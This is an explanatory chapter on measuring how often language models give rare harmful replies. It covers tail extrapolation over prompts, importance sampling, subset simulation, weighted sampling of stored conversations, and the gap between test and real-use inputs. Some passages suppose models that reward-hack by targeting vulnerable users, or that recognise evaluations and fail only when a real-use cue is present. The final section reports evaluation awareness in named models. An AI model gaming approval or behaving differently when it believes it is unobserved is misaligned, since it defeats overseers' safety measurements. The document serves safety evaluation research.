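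The new labels also have to come from someone who can recognise the harm. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reward their own responses according to the probability they assign to them. Repeated rounds make such a model more consistent and less dependent on a good starting point, but the reward adds no separate information about whether a response is harmful. User feedback does add outside information, but it is misleading when users like the harmful response. A model that learns to target vulnerable users then receives more approval in every round, and the new data reinforce the reward model's error.

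## Forecasting rare failures from each prompt's failure probability

The methods so far rely on labels for outputs a model has already produced. But a language model picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it computes, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one the next time. A developer who can measure the probability of a harmful reply can therefore learn even from prompts that have never produced one.

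### What a measured probability adds to a label

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a single reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. The prevalence is the average of this probability over all the prompts that users send. A prevalence of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every prompt fails 0.1% of the time, or that one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. An overseer can tell these cases apart using elicitation probabilities, but not using one labelled output per prompt. If all prompts have the same elicitation probability, measuring it for one prompt gives the exact prevalence. If every prompt either always or never fails, each probability is 0 or 1, so measuring 1,000 of them reveals no more about the prevalence than 1,000 labels would.

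Real models seem to lie between these extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested 313 harmful requests on several small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when they always chose the most likely next token, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

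Drawing 10,000 samples per prompt takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead. The model computes a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. This takes only one pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a billion. An overseer who has only users' ratings cannot do this, and an auditor who can run the model but not see its probabilities has to sample repeatedly.

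### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues start with m evaluation prompts, drawn from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is at about the level that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

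ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten points. To forecast the worst of n prompts, it sets S to 1/n and solves for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ)).

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 with probability one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, so the forecast failure probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

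The score uses two logarithms because a probability cannot exceed 1. With only one logarithm, the forecast would grow a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, reaching 100% at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

Small differences in the data can change the forecast a lot. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had failed with probability 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18% instead of 1.7%.

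### Why the tail might be straight

*Extreme value theory* studies the largest of many random draws. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns what happens to the distribution of this maximum as the number of draws grows. If the distribution settles into a fixed shape after suitable shifting and rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. One is the *Gumbel distribution*, for which the maximum stays below x with probability

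exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the chance of exceeding it is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that chance is a straight line in x. The single draws have the same straight tail, because the chance that any of k draws exceeds a very high level is almost exactly k times the chance for one draw.

The theorem does not determine which of the three families applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Since −ln p is the model's loss on the harmful reply, and searching more prompts for the worst one is also optimisation, the same pattern may hold. This is a reasonable guess that needs testing.

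The tail may also approach a straight line slowly. Suppose the scores followed a bell curve, which belongs to the Gumbel family in the limit. A line through the levels exceeded by one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000 would put the level exceeded by one in 100,000 at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true level is 4.3. The forecast would be too high, which is the safer error. If the tail falls off more slowly than a straight line, the forecast is too low.

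### Worst-prompt risk, behaviour frequency and total risk

The fitted line can answer three different questions. The *worst-prompt risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only prompts that fail fairly reliably. The *total risk* is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of the n prompts receives one reply:

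1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Extending the line from the worked example gives the following forecasts.

| Prompts in use | Worst-prompt risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

Total risk grows much faster because many small probabilities add up. With a million prompts, a harmful reply is likely even though the worst prompt probably fails less than 10% of the time. The behaviour frequency does not depend on the number of prompts in use. On this line, about one prompt in 2.6 million fails more than 10% of the time.

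The line also implies a prevalence of about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, an overseer would need about 2.3 million labelled outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure directly. The forecast can use just 1,000 prompts because it relies on an assumption about the tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, an AI model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They also made forecasts with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

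For worst-prompt risk, the line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. Underestimates make a model look safer than it is. With 1,000 evaluation prompts instead of 100, the line's average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline hardly improved.

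The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method therefore usually works well but sometimes fails badly, and it is impossible to tell from a single forecast whether it is badly wrong.

The method's advantage over the baseline was larger for behaviour frequency, where its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 3.7, than for total risk, where the errors were 1.3 and 2.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined ten questions into one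 measure, the two methods did about equally well.

The fixed sentence is only a stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the evaluation set. The error was small partly because a few hundred replies cannot reveal very small probabilities, which left less room for large errors. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst prompt failed less than half the time in the evaluation set but more than half the time in the larger set.

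Some error would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight, because ten scores are a small sample. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) calculate in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that when the larger set has about 20 times as many prompts as the evaluation set, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the number of prompts by a factor of about 25. In the worked example, the forecast for 20,000 prompts is 0.44%, and an error of that size would put the true figure at 0.007% or 4.6%, depending on its direction.

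Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the fitted line tends to rise too steeply. When the tail is straight and there are 100 times as many prompts in use as in evaluation, the average forecast for the worst prompt is as high as it should be for 460 times as many prompts as in evaluation. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates in only 34% of cases rather than half.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

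A different kind of extrapolation estimates the elicitation probability of a single prompt. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) uses a second version of the model that fails much more often. The method blends the two models' predictions for each next token, with a weight α that runs from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the model of interest. At intermediate weights, failures are common enough to count. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They fit this line and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the failure rate of the model of interest.

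Suppose 200 replies at each of three weights contain 80 failures at α = 0.4, 20 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.6. The rate falls by a factor of four at each step, so extrapolating to α = 1 gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate directly would take tens of thousands of replies. But if chance had produced eight failures at α = 0.6 instead of five, the estimate would be almost four times as high.

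Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful requests that the model had not complied with in 100 attempts. The method had to separate requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. It did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. They measured performance by AUROC, which depends only on how the method ranks the requests. If every estimate were ten times too low, the score would be the same, so this result does not show that the estimated rates are accurate.

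The straight line is also only an observation about these two models. A reader's comment on the article gives a case where it would mislead. The model of interest uses one insult once in a million replies and another once in 100,000, but the less safe version almost never uses the second. As the less safe version gains weight, only the first insult becomes more common. The extrapolation then gives a rate of one in a million, but the true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

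A developer could use this method to estimate the probability of failure across repeated replies to each prompt, then use the method by Jones and colleagues to extrapolate over prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar combination with its own estimates for single prompts. Reweighted samples, the subject of the next section, could also provide these estimates.

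### The assumptions that replace samples

A forecast over prompts requires evaluation prompts from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use, matching in wording as well as topic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* had an AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, searching for bad prompts can show where a model fails, but a probability of failure is meaningful only for a specified distribution of prompts.

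Forecasts can be accurate when the prompts are well matched. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of its reworded requests to predict the risk from the worst prompt in the other 70%, and the predictions agreed well with the results. But this was an easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split tends to put versions of the same request in both.

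The tail must also continue smoothly beyond the evaluation data. The ten highest scores cannot confirm this, because the forecast concerns prompts rarer than any of them.

When the probabilities come from sampled replies, the forecast also depends on judging each reply accurately. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. A prompt that fails once in a million replies and one that fails once in 10,000 would then both appear to fail about 1% of the time, and the false alarms would hide the tail. Missed harm distorts the forecast much less if the judge misses the same share for every prompt. A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies lowers every elicitation probability by 10%, which hardly moves the line. But if the judge misses one kind of harm entirely, the forecast omits it too.

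### How a separate cluster of failures breaks the forecast

The forecast can be badly wrong even when the evaluation prompts are a fair random sample. Suppose the worked example describes ordinary prompts correctly, but one prompt in 10,000 is of a separate kind, perhaps a request in an unusual format, and gets a harmful reply half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The overseer would then forecast a worst-prompt risk of 1.7% and a total risk of 12% for 100,000 prompts. But about ten of those 100,000 prompts would be of the separate kind, so the worst-prompt risk would be at least 50% and a harmful reply would be almost certain.

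Schwarzer and Niekum considered replacing the straight line with a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible family that can also describe tails that fall off more slowly. This can correct for a curved tail, but it can't account for a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about that kind. By the rule of three, the overseer needs about 30,000 evaluation prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one prompt of the missing kind.

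Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60.

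As a remedy, they propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger set that stands in for real use, then train the model so that the forecast from the evaluation set matches the results in the larger set. They tested this in a game where a small model had to keep a password secret and the evaluation set usually lacked a rare kind of attack. The training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60.

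Such training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without it, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. On the WildChat prompts, another version, which changed the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. The developer must already have enough prompts to include the rare kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the trained models only on kinds of prompts that had appeared in training.

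## Sampling where failures are more likely

An overseer can estimate how often a rare failure occurs by using *importance sampling*, which means drawing samples from a source in which failures are common and then correcting the count for the change of source. This can reduce the number of samples needed a thousandfold, but it can also give an estimate that is much too low even though it looks precise.

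### Counting each failure at its true weight

Suppose that a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt once in 1,000 times. A less safe version of the model does so half the time, and every harmful reply is exactly 500 times as likely from it as from the original. If the overseer draws 100 replies from the less safe version and 50 of them are harmful, each counts as only 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate of the original model is then

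50 × (1/500)/100 = 0.001.

The standard error is about 0.0001, a tenth of the rate. The overseer would need about 100,000 replies from the original model to get an equally precise estimate.

Usually the ratio differs from one reply to the next. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and let Q(x) be its probability under the *proposal*, the distribution that the overseer samples from. After N samples, the estimate is

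(1/N) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the reply's *weight*.

The proposal produces a given harmful reply x with probability Q(x), and the reply counts for P(x)/Q(x). Its average contribution per draw is therefore Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x). Adding these contributions over all harmful replies gives the original model's failure rate, so the estimate is *unbiased*, or correct on average, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply the original model can.

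### Why a precise estimate can be far too low

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in almost every run. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful reply. It recommends a dangerous dose with probability 0.0006 and a dangerous drug combination with probability 0.0004, so its total failure rate is still 0.001. The proposal recommends the dangerous dose in half of its replies but the dangerous combination in only one in 10,000. A dangerous dose then has a weight of 0.0012, and a dangerous combination a weight of 4.

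In 99% of runs with 100 samples, no dangerous combination appears. The estimate is then about 0.0006, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0007, which excludes the true rate. In most of the remaining runs, one dangerous combination adds 4/100 to the estimate, which makes it about 40 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but an overseer usually has only one run. The overseer would need about 30,000 samples from this proposal for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous combination. If the proposal never produced one, the estimate would stay near 0.0006 however many samples the overseer drew.

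Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

(p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here p is the true failure rate and r is the share of the proposal's samples that are failures. The first term shrinks as failures become more common in the proposal. The last term uses the chi-squared divergence, this time between the original model's failures and the proposal's. It is zero when the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor, and it grows when the proposal raises some failures' probabilities much less than others'. In the example with two kinds of failure, χ² is about 800, and the variance is 60% larger than that of plain sampling.

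The overseer cannot see this in a typical run. A common check is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failure found. It falls when a few failures have most of the weight. Fifty dangerous doses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50, the highest possible for 50 failures. With unlimited data, the effective sample size would be only about 0.1% of the number of failures. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the observed weights are not enough to certify that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

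Long replies make uneven weights more likely, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model gives each token in a 200-token reply a probability 3% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 370.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and one sample would be enough to find it. But building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods can only approximate the ideal proposal.

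### Importance sampling against activation extrapolation

Importance sampling works only if someone can find failures to sample. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, compared it with a method that can estimate a failure rate without finding any failures.

In Wu and Hilton's setting, the model always outputs its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. Each prompt is a string of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently at random from a source such as English words, Spanish text or Python code. The task is to estimate how often such a prompt makes the model output one particular rare token. Wu and Hilton used eight sources of prompts and three small models, with one, two and four layers.

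They tried two kinds of importance sampling. The independent-token method samples each position in the prompt separately, choosing tokens more often if they tend to push the model towards the target. The random-walk method changes a prompt one token at a time and favours prompts that give the target a high score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that lead to the target, for example when a model outputs the target only if the last two tokens of the prompt match.

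*Activation extrapolation* uses only ordinary prompts. Just before choosing a token, these models compute a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which determines the choice. The main version of the method splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every other, which turns 65,536 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial lists that would lead to the target token.

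How much this helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the rare output. In a simplified case where they contribute equally, about 32,000 prompts are enough to detect an output with a probability of one in a billion. If only one part matters, the method needs about a billion prompts, as plain sampling does. Wu and Hilton also tested a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

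The table converts their results into typical errors, where 5 means that an estimate is too high or too low by a factor of five. The first row shows the error from using the single best estimate for every token. At best, plain sampling does about as well with this budget.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
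| Activation extrapolation with two parts | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk overtook the independent-token method as models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Activation extrapolation improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, so its main problem was its assumption of independence rather than a lack of samples.

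All these errors would be larger in practice. The methods often gave an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first fitted a correction to each method using tokens with known probabilities. An overseer would rarely have cases with known probabilities for fitting such a correction.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in the method that performed worse, because finding a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But treating the output as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

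They also hope to train models to lower their estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. Activation extrapolation might reduce failures even when nobody can find a prompt that causes them.

The experiment was far simpler than real use. As ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out, a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter. The harms that matter usually involve long replies or actions. In principle, the same framework can handle these by using another model to classify replies as harmful or harmless, but the two importance sampling methods would need changes to handle realistic prompts.

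### Estimating the failure rate of a single prompt

Several methods published in 2026 estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the proposal is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. To keep the weights from becoming too uneven, the proposal can blend the two models' probabilities for each token. It can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so each later token has a ratio of exactly 1. An automatic search chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests.

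The researchers tested this on the 313 harmful requests described earlier. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the proposal gave about the same estimate of the failure rate as 10,000 from the original model. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. With 500 samples, it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would include no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, which was rarer.

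The lowest estimates are much less certain. The comparison excluded requests that had produced no harmful reply in 10,000 plain samples, so it could not check rates far below 1 in 10,000. The large differences described earlier between rewordings of the same request may therefore be partly due to the proposal missing some of the ways the model fails.

Weighting does not remove a judge's errors either, so false alarms can still hide a very low failure rate.

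Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal using a score that tends to rise as a failure becomes more likely. This training needs no examples of the failure, which may be hard to obtain when it is extremely rare. For an AI agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, the score could rise whenever the agent issues a delete command. High scores for some harmless actions are acceptable because they only waste samples. But if the score stays low on an important route to the failure, the estimate can be far too low. During training, a penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the penalty becomes stronger when the observed weights are too uneven.

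To check the results, Yang and colleagues chose harmless events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. Most were appearances of a particular token in a short text. The model computes the chance of that token at every step, so even texts without it help to determine how often it appears. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On the smaller of two models, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

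These tests were favourable to the method because the training score closely matched the event. A score that covers all forms of subtle manipulation would be much harder to find. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues found that their method tolerated some mismatch, but errors increased as the mismatch grew.

Dorman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate how common extreme scores are in a model's ordinary output without building a proposal model. They repeatedly make small changes to a text and favour changes that increase its score. Their experiments mainly concerned the readability of simple stories. When Yang and colleagues applied this approach to their own events, it found none of those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Small changes may fail to reach a group of failures very different from the starting text. Yang and colleagues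 developed a competing method, but their result illustrates the same danger of missing one kind of failure.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

All the methods above except Dorman and colleagues' require access to the model's internals, but an outside auditor usually has only prompts and replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses *subset simulation*, an engineering method from 2001 that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method requires a measure of severity. The paper mainly uses the length of the reply, because an excessively long reply wastes computing power.

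In one test, the researchers wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would use at least 20,000 tokens to answer a prompt. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. By making small random changes to these prompts and rejecting any change that took the reply below 878 tokens, they built a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of that set had at least 1,719 tokens. After one more round, the threshold was 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts in the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

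0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.00034.

This took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many would be expected to find only about one such reply. However, the method needs intermediate levels. If a reply either contains a leaked password or does not, the results from the first 1,000 prompts may not show which ones came closest to a leak.

The prompts were also unlike those of real users. The researchers used a small language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, and the choice of that model greatly affected the results. For one open model from Nvidia, the estimated probability of an overlong reply was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. The researchers say their figures do not estimate how common failures are in real use. In four cases where they could compare the method with plain sampling, the average estimates agreed, but they did not check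 events that were much rarer.

| Method | Source of variation | What the overseer needs | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Prompts | Model internals | 1 in a billion |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Replies to one prompt | Model internals and a judge | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Model internals and a training score | 1 in a billion |
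| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Prompts | Prompts, replies and a measure of severity | Events that plain sampling could also measure |

To get a prevalence from single-prompt rates, the overseer must still average them over the prompts that users send.

### Pinterest's sampling by risk score

Once conversations have taken place, the overseer can no longer make failures more common, but can choose which conversations to label. Social media companies face the same problem with posts that break their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for more than a year.

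Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Its existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the chance of selecting an item is roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by this score. A separate AI model then labels the selected items, following a written policy that experts have reviewed. If an item has C views, a selection probability of π and a label Y of 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

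Σ(CY/π)/Σ(C/π),

summed over the sample. With equal numbers of views, an item with a risk score of 0.5 is about ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.05, so its label counts about a tenth as much.

The risk scores never serve as labels. If they did, the estimate would miss any kind of violation that the safety models failed to recognise. Pinterest's system gives every item at least a small chance of selection, so such a violation can still enter the sample, where it gets a large weight. In a simulation where the risk scores became much less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but their intervals became 63% wider.

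In three policy areas, sampling by risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. But favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by raising the risk score to different powers. Using the score itself made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Using its fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. A few violations with low risk scores then had such large weights that the result depended mainly on whether they were sampled.

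In representative configurations, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas and can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. The company does not publish its prevalence figures. By Dobi and colleagues' formula, detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day would require the equivalent of about 900 violations in each daily sample, so the policy area with those figures probably has a prevalence well above 1 in 1,000.

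Labels can also be wrong. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections false. Sampling riskier items more often does not solve this problem. The detections look more reliable because the sample contains a larger share of real violations, but false positives among low-risk items have large weights, and after weighting they again account for about half of the estimated prevalence.

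Pinterest therefore adjusts its labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, and has people check a random part of each sample. It corrects the estimate when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. When the prevalence rises unexpectedly, the system relabels the same items, and experts check the detections that most affect the result.

### Applying the method to AI conversations

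An AI company can use the same design if it stores conversations and gives each one a risk score. The score could come from a judge that costs little to run, from user ratings, or from both. Misleading ratings make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. If users like a certain harm, conversations that contain it may be less likely to be sampled, but each one sampled gets more weight in the estimate.

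Every conversation must have some chance of selection, including those without a rating. The company can limit the largest weights by drawing part of the sample from all conversations with equal probability. If that part is a tenth of the sample, no conversation has a weight above 10.

Experts, or a judge with very few false alarms, can then label the sample. The judge in the earlier example flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the most efficient sample would contain about 600 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations. By the usual formula, these 2,600 expert labels would be enough to estimate the prevalence to within 50%. Random sampling would need 15,400 labels, and prediction-powered inference with the best weight would need 14,200.

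However, this result has the same weakness as the example with two kinds of harmful reply. There is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 unflagged conversations is harmful. If none is, the overseer would estimate a prevalence of about 0.09%, with a narrow interval that doesn't account for the harm the judge missed. A graded risk score can reduce this problem if the harmful conversations the judge misses tend to have middling scores, because the overseer can sample conversations with middling scores more heavily than those with very low scores.

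The task is also harder for AI conversations than for posts. Thousands of people may see the same post, so Pinterest can account for many views by checking one popular item. Most AI conversations have a single user, so a label usually covers only one person's experience. Reviewers can also usually judge an image on its own, while the harm in a conversation may depend on facts outside the transcript.

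### Finding failures and measuring their rate

A red team can find many failures without learning how common they are in real use. If 40 of its 500 prompts get harmful replies, the 8% is not an estimate of prevalence, because nobody knows how often users would write such prompts. Finding nothing doesn't show that failures are rare either, since the red team may have searched in the wrong places.

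To estimate a failure rate from such a search, the overseer needs to know how likely each case was to come up in the search and how likely it is to come up in real use. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance sampling if one can calculate the ratio of these two probabilities. A program that draws prompts at random from known distributions can meet this condition, but a person who makes up prompts cannot, because no one can calculate how likely the person was to think of a particular prompt.

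Methods that measure a rate also produce examples of failure, which the developer can use for training or as tests for later versions of the model. After retraining, the overseer can reuse old samples from a proposal by calculating how likely the new model is to give each reply and updating the weights. This avoids drawing and labelling new samples, but the old ones may not include failures that the retraining introduced.

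## Failures that occur only under conditions the sample lacks

Reweighting can correct for situations that are over- or under-represented in a sample, but not for situations the sample lacks. A model may behave well in every short conversation and still fail after hours of unsupervised work. In 2026, some OpenAI staff began to use a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. If the failures needed long tasks to appear, running the old tests more often would not have revealed them.

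### From the tested rate to the rate in use

Let P be the distribution of inputs in testing and Q the distribution in real use. An input here is everything the model receives, including its instructions and any files. Suppose the model fails on a set A of inputs. The probabilities of A under P and Q cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between P and Q, so

Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

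The failure rate in use, Q(A), is at most the tested rate, P(A), plus the distance. This bound also holds if the model fails only some of the time on a given input.

Suppose that 2,995 test outputs are all harmless, which puts the tested failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Suppose also that 2% of real inputs have a feature that no test input has, and that the other 98% have the same distribution as the test inputs. The distance between the test and real distributions is then 0.02, and the overseer can guarantee only that the failure rate in use is below 2.1%, at the same confidence. More tests of the same kind would reduce the 0.1% but not the 2%. To guarantee a rate near 1 in 1,000, the overseer would need a distance well below 0.001.

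Nobody knows the exact distance between a set of tests and real use, but an overseer can show that it is large. Take any classifier that tries to tell test inputs from real ones, and suppose that it labels a share a of the tests and a share b of the real inputs as tests. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on the two groups, (a + 1 − b)/2. The inputs that it labels as tests form a set with probability a under P and b under Q, so

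TV(P, Q) ≥ a − b = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

The model itself can serve as the classifier. If it can tell tests from real use with a balanced accuracy of 90%, the distance between test and real inputs is at least 0.8. Even if the model passed every test, the bound would allow it to fail on 80% or more of real inputs, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. The bound is also attainable. If 80% of real inputs contain a cue that no test contains, a model that fails exactly when it sees the cue will pass every test and fail on 80% of real inputs.

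This calculation shows what the tests cannot rule out. It is not evidence that the model misbehaves, because a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way. The distance counts every difference between the inputs, including formatting differences that do not affect behaviour.

An overseer who knows more about the inputs can sometimes do better. If no input is more than B times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most B times the tested rate. Suppose a cue is present in 90% of tests and 10% of real inputs, and the inputs match in all other respects. The balanced accuracy is again 90%, but no input is more than nine times as common in use as in testing, so a tested rate below 0.1% guarantees a rate below 0.9% in use. B is hard to find, because the inputs that matter most may be missing from the tests.

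One classifier's poor performance proves little, because another might do better. Measuring even one classifier's balanced accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points, which corresponds to a distance of 0.001, would take about 3.8 million inputs.

### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, covers it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

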